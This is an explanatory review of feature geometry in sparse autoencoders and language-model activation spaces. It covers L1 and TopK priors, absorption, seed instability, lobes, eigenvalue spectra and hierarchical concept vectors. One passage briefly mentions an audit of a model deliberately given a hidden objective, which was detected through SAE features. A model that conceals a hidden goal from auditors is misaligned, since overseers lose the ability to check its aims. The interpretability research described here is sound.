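# Geometric structure among feature directions in language models, and whether block-diagonal or graph-Laplacian priors can encode it

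## Feature directions, sparse dictionaries and the meaning of a prior

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each of its layers, the model computes a vector for every token, often thousands of numbers long, called the token's activation. A single number in this vector rarely has a clear meaning. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one unit of a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

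Directions in activation space are easier to interpret than single numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept, or feature, has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite the earlier finding that, with word vectors, king minus man plus woman lands near queen. The hypothesis requires only the last step, from features to activation, to be linear, so a feature can still depend on the text in a very complicated way.

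A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, and a model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues studied this problem by training tiny networks on synthetic features. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were nearly always present kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the network stored more of them at oblique angles, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in every feature whose direction is not at right angles to it. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm.

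The usual measure of the angle is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, use it in a formal version of the hypothesis with three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, each activation uses only a few of them, and no two directions have a cosine similarity above some small ε in absolute value. The last condition is doubtful. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, leave it out of their assumptions and cite several reports of related features grouping together. If features do cluster, near-orthogonality poorly describes the features within a cluster.

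### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody hands the researcher the directions. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large collection of activations. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, it has two parts:

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

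The encoder turns the activation x into a code z with one number per latent, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder uses the code to rebuild the activation as x̂, a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each column is the decoder direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. Dictionaries can be very large. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations.

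With more latents than dimensions, infinitely many codes rebuild the same activation, so training needs a rule for choosing among them. The classic loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values in the code, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose activations have three numbers and a dictionary has four latents, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and no bias terms. The activation (1.2, 1.6, 0) then has at least two exact reconstructions. One sets latent 1 to 1.2 and latent 2 to 1.6, for an L1 penalty of 2.8λ. The other sets latent 4 to 2, for a penalty of 2λ, and so has the lower loss. The L1 term also shrinks every active latent towards zero, which Gao and colleagues list among its faults. With λ = 0.2, the lowest loss comes from setting latent 4 to 1.9 rather than 2, because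 the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

Gao and colleagues avoid the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries of the encoder's output, a rule they call TopK. If the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each decoder direction, the four latents in the example receive 1.2, 1.6, 0 and 2. TopK with k = 1 keeps the last and rebuilds the activation exactly. Other SAEs are trained with a penalty on the number of active latents (the L0 penalty). *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty for the Qwen3 models.

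### A penalty is a prior

None of these rules includes any relation between latents. This omission amounts to an assumption about the data, which a short calculation with Bayes' rule makes explicit. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) does this calculation for the common SAE types, following an older interpretation of sparse coding from neuroscience.

Suppose that activations arise as x = W_dec z plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², with the dictionary held fixed. Before seeing x, some codes are more likely than others, and the distribution p(z) that expresses this is the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of x given z. After taking logarithms and changing the sign,

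−log p(z | x) = ‖x − W_dec z‖² / 2σ² − log p(z) + constant

The most probable code is the one that minimises the right-hand side. This has the same form as the SAE loss, with the penalty standing where −log p(z) stands. Absorbing the noise scale into λ, the L1 penalty therefore corresponds to

p(z) ∝ exp(−λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)) = exp(−λ|z₁|) × exp(−λ|z₂|) × …

The L1 penalty is a sum over latents, so the corresponding prior is a product with one factor per latent, which means it treats the latents as independent. Each factor is the same Laplace distribution, of which only the positive half matters because ReLU codes are never negative. Under this prior, learning that the latent for "Monday" is active doesn't change the probability that the latent for "weekday" is active, or the one for "enzyme". *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) derives the same loss from a model of documents as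 mixtures of topics, and it also explicitly assumes that the topics are independent.

TopK has no penalty to convert, but its hard limit on the number of active latents also acts as a prior. Lubana and colleagues derive a prior in which all sets of K latents are equally likely to be the active set and the strengths within the set are independent. The latents themselves are not quite independent, since one active latent leaves fewer places for the others. With K = 64 and 16,384 latents, the chance that a given latent is active falls from 0.391% to 0.385% once another is known to be active. This dependence is tiny and, more importantly, identical for every pair.

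The latents of a trained SAE can still depend on one another, because the prior is only one term in the loss and latents will fire together wherever good reconstruction requires it. The prior matters when several codes reconstruct an activation about equally well, as is normal in a large dictionary. The derivation is also inexact. As Mencattini and colleagues note, the encoder computes its code in one pass instead of searching for the best one, so even a well-trained SAE only approximates the most probable code.

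The loss is also a sum over tokens, so by the same argument the prior treats the codes of different tokens as independent. Lubana and colleagues show that this assumption fits language badly, since the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation in the models they examined.

### Directions, activity and inputs

Independence across latents and independence across tokens are different assumptions, and a researcher can relax one without touching the other. Neither is a statement about where the decoder directions point. Structure can therefore sit in three places, which discussions of "feature geometry" often run together. The four-latent dictionary from above is enough to pull them apart. Suppose it gives four tokens these codes:

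| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Latents 2 and 4 have similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, while the directions of latents 1 and 3 are orthogonal. Their activity shows the opposite pattern. The covariance of two latents is the average, over tokens, of the product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise together. It is 0.5 for latents 1 and 3, and −0.25 for latents 2 and 4, which are never active on the same token. Li and colleagues also measure direction and activity separately on a real dictionary. They compute one affinity between latents from the dot products of decoder directions and another from how often two latents fire within the same block of 256 tokens, then check whether the two affinities agree.

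The third kind of structure is between the inputs, which are the rows of the table. Tokens B and C share no active latent, yet their activations have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Inputs also have positions in a text or an image, which an ordinary SAE does not use. Mencattini and colleagues prove this for images by showing that shuffling an image's patches together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged.

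Terms for structured priors, such as "block-diagonal", can apply to matrices that measure different things. A matrix is block-diagonal if, after some reordering, its large entries fall into square blocks along the diagonal and the rest are close to zero. The entries may be cosines between decoder directions. They may also be co-activations, as in *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure*, where each block is a family of latents that fire on the same documents. Or they may be similarities between tokens, with one block for each episode of a story.

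The word "graph" is used even more loosely. Mencattini and colleagues use a graph whose nodes are image patches and whose edges join neighbours. *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a graph over latents whose edges represent conditional dependence, the association that remains between two latents after accounting for the others. Plain correlation cannot isolate this, because two latents can be correlated only through a third. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues use a graph whose nodes are the model's neurons and smooth each decoder direction over it.

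### What the independence assumption may cost

The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* argues that an SAE succeeds only to the extent that its built-in assumptions match how concepts are organised in the data. A mismatch could help explain three faults that researchers have documented.

The first is what Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents there were three, which responded mainly to letters, digits and encoded ASCII text respectively, and with 16,384 there were many more. Splitting is not always a defect, since the finer latents can be meaningful in their own right. But it makes the number of latents per concept depend on the dictionary's size, and nothing in the code shows that the latents for one concept belong together.

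Absorption is more misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S, and did so fairly well, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its decoder direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component, ablating the latent no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, so the latent's effect on that task came mostly from the component.

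This happens because the L1 penalty is lower when one latent represents both features. Let "starts with S" and "short" have orthogonal directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. Representing the word with two separate latents gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the directions gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. Every "short" starts with S, so the "starts with S" latent adds no information here, but a penalty that assumes independence still counts it in full. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, but absorption appeared when one fired only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. Absorption also distorts the geometry among latents. In the example above, the merged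 latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the "starts with S" latent, although the underlying features are orthogonal.

The third fault is instability across random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found less instability in 96 smaller SAEs trained on GPT-2. They counted a latent as recurring when another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the average latent recurred in about three quarters of the runs. The latents that almost never recurred contributed little to reconstruction. Together they spanned largely the same subspace from run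 to run, which suggests that each SAE had picked different axes for it. This subspace was large, with an effective dimension around 60% of that of the full activation space.

Some of the instability is probably unrelated to priors over concepts. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes part of it to the encoder and decoder having separate weights, which leaves them too loosely constrained relative to each other during optimisation, and reports much better agreement between seeds after changing how the two are trained.

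These problems matter in practice to anyone who wants to rely on SAEs. Li and colleagues mention an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and one team of auditors found it quickly by inspecting SAE features. A latent that tracks deception in most contexts but fails to activate in a few, because a more specific latent has absorbed it, would be unreliable for such an audit.

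Yuxiao Li and colleagues proposed a remedy in a 2025 series of posts. They argued that activations have a rich geometry, which should be found first and then built into the prior by replacing the standard SAE's independent latents with block-diagonal and graph-Laplacian covariances. A block-diagonal covariance lets latents vary together within a group but not across groups, while a graph-Laplacian covariance favours similar activity in latents that a graph links. However, they measured the geometry with cosine similarities, whereas a covariance over codes describes activity. Using the first to set the second assumes that features pointing in similar directions are also active together, which is false for latents 2 and 4 in the table above.

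## How the directions in trained dictionaries are arranged

Before building geometry into a prior, a researcher needs to know what geometry a trained dictionary has. The broadest survey is *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li and colleagues, which covers publicly released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional activations. They treated each decoder direction as a point, looked for shapes made of four points and regions of thousands of points, and examined the outline of the whole cloud.

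### Parallelograms

The vectors for man, woman, king and queen form a parallelogram if the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen. Li and colleagues searched for such shapes, which they call crystals, and also accepted trapezoids, whose two steps are parallel but differ in length. Their example is Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, where each step leads from a country to its capital. They subtracted every vector from every other and sorted the differences with K-means, which groups vectors around a fixed number of averages. Two nearly equal differences are opposite sides of a parallelogram. Scaling all differences to the same length before clustering finds trapezoids as well.

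The search over decoder directions "found mostly noise", so the researchers turned to the model's own activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations from an earlier dataset. The quadruples formed poor parallelograms there too, partly because the main axis of variation among the differences followed word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. To remove such distractors, they used linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which takes vectors with class labels (here, the relation each pair belongs to) and finds a projection that separates the classes widely compared with the spread inside each class. After this step, the differences formed tight clusters, one per relation, and the quadruples came much closer to parallelograms.

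The improvement is less impressive because LDA receives the relations as input. When there are fewer labelled pairs than dimensions, some projection will group the pairs into tight clusters under almost any labelling, even a random one. Testing on word pairs held out from the fit would be fairer. The improvement is also in activations, so it does not change the negative result of the search among decoder directions.

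### Lobes

The evidence is better at the middle scale. Here Li and colleagues used one SAE for layer 12, with about 16,000 latents and an average of 41 of them active per token. They asked whether latents that fire together also point in similar directions, and first grouped the latents without using their directions. To do this, they ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large text collection, through the model, cut them into blocks of 256 tokens, and recorded which latents exceeded an activity of 1 in each block.

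For any two latents, these records give four counts: the number of blocks in which both are active (n₁₁), only the first is (n₁₀), only the second is (n₀₁), and neither is (n₀₀). The researchers tried five ways of turning these counts into an affinity. The last two columns compare two cases with 1,000 blocks, where one latent is active in 100 blocks and the other in 20. In one case, both are active in 2 blocks, the number expected if they are independent. In the other, both are active in 10.

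| Affinity | Formula | 2 shared blocks | 10 shared blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (n₁₁ + n₀₀) / all blocks | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Jaccard | n₁₁ / (n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Dice | 2n₁₁ / (2n₁₁ + n₁₀ + n₀₁) | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Overlap | n₁₁ / blocks of the rarer latent | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Phi | (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(product of the four totals) | 0 | 0.19 |

The four totals under the square root are the numbers of blocks with and without each latent. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two binary variables, and it is the only one of the five measures that is always zero when the latents are independent. Simple matching barely changes because most latents are inactive in most blocks, and it counts blocks where both are inactive as agreement.

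The researchers then applied spectral clustering, which treats the latents as nodes of a graph, with affinities as edge weights, and cuts the graph where the connections are weak. With two groups, the clustering separated latents active on code and mathematics from latents active on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. They identified these subjects by running 10,000 more documents through the model and noting which group had the largest share of its latents firing in each block of text. They call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain.

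To test whether the lobes occupy separate regions of activation space, they clustered the latents again by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. They also trained a logistic regression on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest. Phi gave the best agreement on both tests. The mutual information was 954 standard deviations above a baseline with shuffled cosine cluster labels, and the regression scored 74 standard deviations above a baseline with random directions in place of the trained ones.

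These margins rule out chance, but they do not measure how strong the agreement is. The spread of shuffled scores shrinks as the number of latents grows, so with 16,000 latents even a modest overlap lies many standard deviations from the shuffled mean. The lobes are also very coarse, with thousands of latents each, whereas a prior with one block for the days of the week would need structure among about seven.

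### The outline of the cloud

At the largest scale, the natural starting assumption is that the feature directions form an isotropic Gaussian cloud, one with no preferred direction. The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix are its variances along its principal axes. They would all be equal in an infinitely large isotropic sample, but in a finite one they spread out slightly, following the Marchenko–Pastur law. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest eigenvalue under this law is only about 1.1 times the hundredth largest.

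Li and colleagues found a much steeper decline. The 100 largest eigenvalues of the decoder directions roughly followed a power law in their rank, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, which makes the first nearly nine times the hundredth. At layers 0 and 24 the slopes were −0.24 and −0.25, so the ratio was about three. The eigenvalues of the activations fell more slowly than those of the decoder directions, so the overall spread of the activations does not fully explain the shape of the dictionary. The paper left open what causes the steeper decline.

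The researchers also tried to measure clustering directly. They estimated the cloud's entropy from the distances between neighbouring points and subtracted it from the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance. A larger gap should mean more clustering. They conclude that clustering is strongest in the middle layers, but they also describe the gap as smaller there, which by their definition would mean less clustering. The eigenvalue slopes are safer evidence that the layers differ.

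Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, approached the unevenness differently, using a quantity called leverage. Let Φ be the matrix whose F columns are the decoder directions, scaled to length 1, in d dimensions. The leverage of latent i is

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ

It is low for a direction in a crowded part of the space and high for one in a part that few others use. The leverages always add up to d, so what varies is how evenly the latents share them. The researchers summarise this in a ratio,

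R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σ 1/hᵢ − F)

which is 1 when every latent has the same leverage and larger otherwise. It also measures the interference that remains when someone reads the features out linearly in the best possible way, relative to the theoretical minimum.

Random dictionaries scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 matrices from trained models (24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from a language model) scored higher, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The highest score came from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, while that model's last layer scored 1.0178. The peak in the middle layers matches the slopes in Gemma, although two of the five groups of matrices did not have this peak.

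A low R does not rule out clusters. Borobia and colleagues point out that a dictionary made of several copies of the same orthogonal basis has an R of exactly 1, although every direction in it has a perfect duplicate. R and the eigenvalues describe the whole set of directions, so neither can establish that small families of latents form blocks.

### A heatmap of family relations

*Detecting block-diagonal structures in LM activations* (Li, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for blocks. It belongs to the series that proposed block-diagonal priors and shares its first author with *The Geometry of Concepts*. Li, Baker and colleagues computed the cosine similarities between vectors for five relations (parent, sibling, spouse, uncle and grandparent) and ordered the rows of the 5×5 matrix to group nuclear-family relations and in-law relations. The mean similarity was about 0.72 within blocks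 and 0.18 across them. After removing distractors with LDA, they found three sub-clusters in the nuclear-family block, for parent and child, sibling, and grandparent. A linear regression predicted "uncle" from "parent" and "sibling" with a mean squared error of about 1, compared with about 7 for a random target.

The study used synthetic embeddings made for a toy family-tree experiment, and its five relations give only ten pairs to compare. It therefore does not establish that features in a language model are arranged in blocks.

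This result is weak evidence, even for a toy example. Three relations are listed as sub-clusters of the nuclear block, which leaves "spouse" and "uncle" in the other. Five relations can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in only ten ways, so a random division would match the best one a tenth of the time. The sub-clusters correspond to individual relations, which LDA will tend to produce if those relations were its class labels. The regression is compared with a random target, which is easy to beat, and predicting "spouse" from the same two vectors would be a harder comparison. If the result holds, it also counts against a strictly block-diagonal prior, which allows no links between blocks, because "uncle" is in a different block from "parent" and "sibling".

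The order of the rows affects how convincing the blocks in these heatmaps look. If a researcher fixes the categories in advance, the difference between the within-block and across-block means is a fair statistic, and shuffling the category labels shows how large that difference would be by chance. But if the order comes from clustering the same matrix, bright squares appear along the diagonal even in noise, because the algorithm places the most similar items next to each other.

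t-SNE plots need similar caution. The method places high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay close, but it distorts larger distances. The sizes of clusters and the gaps between them therefore carry little information. Li and colleagues include t-SNE plots of their lobes, but they ran their tests on the original directions, so their evidence for the lobes does not depend on the plots.

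### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is a set of random directions. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so even 0.1 is unusual for a single pair. The nearest neighbour of a random direction is only slightly closer in a larger set, with an expected cosine similarity of about 0.08 among 16,384 directions and 0.10 among a million. Size probably matters much more in trained dictionaries, because feature splitting produces several latents for one concept. Counts of close neighbours are therefore hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes.

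Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter one, which draws directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. If activations vary mostly along a few axes, these directions concentrate around those axes and resemble one another even when they share no concept. A claim that concepts form clusters should therefore rest on more clustering than this baseline produces.

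Earlier work found that the vectors for categories such as animals form simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same geometry in two baselines, nonsensical categories of randomly chosen words and the output vectors of an untrained model. Almost any small collection of points in a high-dimensional space forms a simplex.

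*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters the decoder directions of SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. For each cluster with more than three members, it counts the principal axes needed to capture 80% of the variance. The median cluster had 2.18 times as many directions as axes in GPT-2 and 1.67 times as many in Mistral, which the paper takes as a sign of shared low-dimensional structure. But directions that are all at the same angle to one another, with no such structure beyond their closeness, give ratios between 1.25 and 1.5. The GPT-2 result is clearly above this baseline, while the Mistral result is only a little above it.

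Cosine similarity can miss structure too. Seven directions spaced evenly around a circle share a plane, but some pairs are almost opposite and the average similarity is negative, so a heatmap would not show them as a bright block. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by grouping decoder directions by the low-dimensional subspace they span, whatever the angles between them. The order within the subspace also matters. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues that the days of the week are interesting because they lie on a circle in the right order, which neither high similarity nor a shared subspace would imply.

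Any of these measurements could also differ on another training run, because SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their latents. A pattern found in one dictionary therefore needs to be checked in others, especially for TopK dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose found to depend more on the seed than dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty.

### From the model or from the SAE

Structure that exceeds every random baseline may still come from the SAE rather than the model. Training the same kind of SAE on a language model with random weights can test this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that latents from such SAEs can score about as well on automated interpretability tests as latents from trained models. The two kinds of latents differ in geometry, however. Borobia and colleagues compared two published sets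 of SAEs, one for the small model SmolLM2-135M and one for a randomly initialised copy. Both sets used the same recipe, data and ten layers. R was between 1.0038 and 1.0065 for the random copy, close to the value for a random dictionary, and higher at every layer for the trained model. At least for this pair, the excess unevenness comes mostly from what the model has learned.

The same may not hold for the lobes. In many SAEs, a latent's encoder and decoder directions are similar, so latents with similar directions also tend to activate on the same inputs. Some agreement between direction and joint activity would therefore appear even with a random model. Repeating the lobe tests on SmolLM2's random copy would show how much agreement to expect from this effect.

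Good performance does not guarantee that a dictionary's geometry is meaningful either. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with decoder directions fixed at random values. These explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for a normal SAE of the same type. In another SAE type, a classifier that used a single latent to detect a concept reached 70% accuracy with either fixed random directions or normally trained ones. In a milder version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the explained variance reached 79%. That restriction still leaves room for clusters. If orthogonal directions all turn as far as allowed towards a common axis, the cosine similarity between any two of them becomes 0.36. The experiment shows that high scores require little learning of directions, but it does not show that the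 learned arrangement is meaningless.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry*, studied how the layout of inputs changes when an SAE encodes them. The total distance between clusters of inputs shrank in eight of nine combinations of model and concept. But they compressed the activations and the codes separately with UMAP, so the distances before and after encoding are not on the same scale.

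The most direct answer comes from theory. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, takes the L1 objective from the previous section, assumes that the SAE finds the best code for every activation, and works out which dictionaries can be optimal. One condition concerns every pair of latents a and b. If there is a token on which both are off, then

1 − cos(a, b) ≤ the largest value of z_b / mean(z_b) on tokens where a is off

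where cos(a, b) is the cosine similarity of the two decoder directions and z_b is the activity of b. Suppose b is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1. Its mean is then 0.01. If b is active even once while a is off, the right-hand side is 100. The left-hand side can never exceed 2, so any angle between the two directions is allowed.

Families of mutually exclusive concepts, such as animal species, satisfy a joint version of the condition just as easily. If qⱼ is the share of tokens on which concept j is active, the condition for each concept k is

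Σ qⱼ(1 − cos(k, j)) ≤ 1, summed over all other concepts j

Each bracket is at most 2, so every arrangement passes if the whole family is absent from at least half of the tokens. Dorrell also shows that when each latent encodes one concept and the penalty is weak, the decoder directions approach the directions in which the concepts are embedded in the data. For a family like this, a block in the dictionary can therefore reflect a block in the model reasonably accurately.

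If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, as in a hierarchy, the right-hand side is 0 for that pair, and the condition can hold only if the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore has to use mutually exclusive latents instead of these two, which is how the theory accounts for both splitting and absorption.

Absorption can create a block among the decoder directions even when the underlying features have none. Suppose "dog", "labrador" and "poodle" have orthogonal directions, and "dog" is present at equal strength alongside either breed. After absorption, the labrador and poodle latents each point halfway between "dog" and their own breed, so their similarity to each other is 0.5. The activations for labradors and poodles also have a similarity of 0.5, because both contain the "dog" direction. But a researcher who treated the decoder directions as the model's feature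 directions would wrongly conclude that the labrador and poodle features were close together.

Dictionary size has a related effect. The L1 penalty is lower when one latent points straight at an activation than when two latents add up to it. With unlimited latents, the optimal SAE therefore has one latent for every direction in which activations lie, measured from its bias, except for activations very close to the bias. The decoder directions then match the directions of the activations. Real dictionaries are much smaller, but they move toward this optimum as they grow, so a cluster in a large dictionary may only reflect that many activations lie in that region.

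Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and found no violations in 14 million pairs of latents. Applying the same SAE to layer 4, which it was not trained on, produced 146 violations. The condition is easy to satisfy, because each pair needs only one suitable token. The theory also covers the L1 penalty with ideal codes, while Li and colleagues describe their SAEs as trained with an L0 penalty, so the theory can only suggest which distortions to look for in Gemma.

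Researchers have found that SAEs for Gemma 2 contain pairs of latents that point in opposite directions and are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative activations. Dorrell proves that when a single quantity is above its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the best non-negative code with a weak penalty represents it with two opposite latents. A similarity near −1 in a heatmap may therefore mean that the SAE has split one variable between two latents.

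## How known concepts are laid out in activation space

The geometry of a trained dictionary comes partly from the model and partly from the SAE. Researchers can bypass the SAE by measuring where known concepts, such as kinds of animal or days of the week, lie in the model's activation space. This won't reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, but it lets researchers compare the layout with known facts about the concepts, and change an activation to see whether the output changes accordingly.

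### Categories inside categories

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the model's last step, where it turns an activation into a prediction. Each token y in the vocabulary has an output vector γ(y). If the final activation for a text x is λ(x), the probability that y comes next is

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

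The dot product in the exponent is the token's logit, and the probabilities depend only on the logits. Multiplying every output vector by an invertible matrix A, and every activation by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all logits unchanged, but two output vectors that were at right angles may no longer be. The probabilities therefore don't determine the angles between vectors.

Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product" based on meaning, under which two concepts are at right angles if they can vary independently, as a word's language and the sex of the person it refers to can. They estimate this inner product by whitening the output vectors, which rescales them so that their variance is the same in every direction.

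Park and colleagues then define a concept's vector by its effect. Adding the animal vector to an activation, for example, should make animal words more likely without affecting unrelated concepts or favouring some animals over others. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the animal vector, and with a suitable origin every other word has a dot product of zero. The shared dot product also sets the vector's length, because it equals the length squared. From this, they prove that a parent concept's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the parent's and child's vectors, and hence to the differences among its children's vectors.

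Take these three vectors as an example:

- animal = (2, 0, 0)
- mammal = (2, 1, 0)
- bird = (2, 0, 1)

The steps from animal to mammal and from animal to bird are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the mammal vector minus the bird vector is (0, 1, −1). All three are orthogonal to the animal vector. Adding the animal vector to an activation raises the logit of every animal word by 4, so the odds of "dog" against "eagle" stay the same.

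With a third child, such as fish, the children form a triangle, and with a fourth they form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues prove that mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can set their probabilities freely. Meaningless categories also form simplices, so the more informative prediction is that each category's words gather at its corner. In a reply to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Park acknowledged that real words scatter slightly around the corners.

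This geometry can look very different depending on how a dictionary encodes it. With one latent per concept, mammal and bird have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.89 with animal, which would appear as a bright block in a heatmap. Park and colleagues note that an SAE may struggle to separate such similar directions, and suggest encoding animal, mammal minus animal, and bird minus animal instead. In this example, those three directions are orthogonal, so the block disappears. The relation between the concepts then appears in when the latents are active, because the latent for mammal minus animal is active only when the one for animal is.

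A prior that suits the second encoding needs nested blocks, in which a child feature can be active only when its parent is. The standard L1 penalty favours the first encoding, for the same reason that it causes absorption.

### The WordNet test

To test the theory, Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They took the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. For each category, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words using a variant of linear discriminant analysis, then projected the remaining words onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the output vectors among the words, the average for held-out members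 fell to around 0. This is good evidence that most of the categories have their own direction. The results for Llama 3 8B were largely the same.

The evidence for right angles is harder to interpret. For each category, Park and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the parent vector and the step from parent to child, and found values close to 0. A randomly chosen parent gave values far from 0, but this is a weak control. The step is the child vector minus the parent vector, so the similarity tends to be negative even when the parent and child are unrelated. If their vectors have equal length and are at right angles, for example, it is −0.71.

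Shuffling the output vectors is a better control, but at first it also gave values close to 0, because a child category's words are a subset of its parent's, which produces right angles even in random data. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The values for the real vectors stayed close to 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2. Park replied that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and that the second added them.

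Even so, some of the result probably follows from the arithmetic alone. If each concept's vector were the average of its words' vectors, and each parent's words were divided among its children, the parent vector would be a weighted average of the child vectors. With the same weights, the differences between the child and parent vectors would average to zero, and so would their dot products with the parent. Values would therefore centre on 0 whatever the data, and only their spread would be informative. The LDA estimates are not plain averages, but Park and colleagues describe the two as similar. Separate sampling mainly shows that words in a real category have enough in common for different samples to give nearly the same parent vector.

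*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) also concludes that the hierarchy is real but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. Within a WordNet subtree, the first principal components separate the large branches and later ones separate finer branches. The paper attributes this pattern to how often words appear near each other.

Park and colleagues also added the direction from plant to animal and measured the change in the logits. On average, the logits of animal words rose by 5.13 relative to those of plant words, while the logits of reptile words fell by only 0.06 relative to those of mammal words. The standard deviation for the second comparison was 1.22, however, so individual pairs of words did shift. Results were similar for two other pairs of parent concepts. These results are not fully independent of the geometry,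 because adding a vector at the final layer changes each word's logit by the dot product of that vector and the word's output vector.

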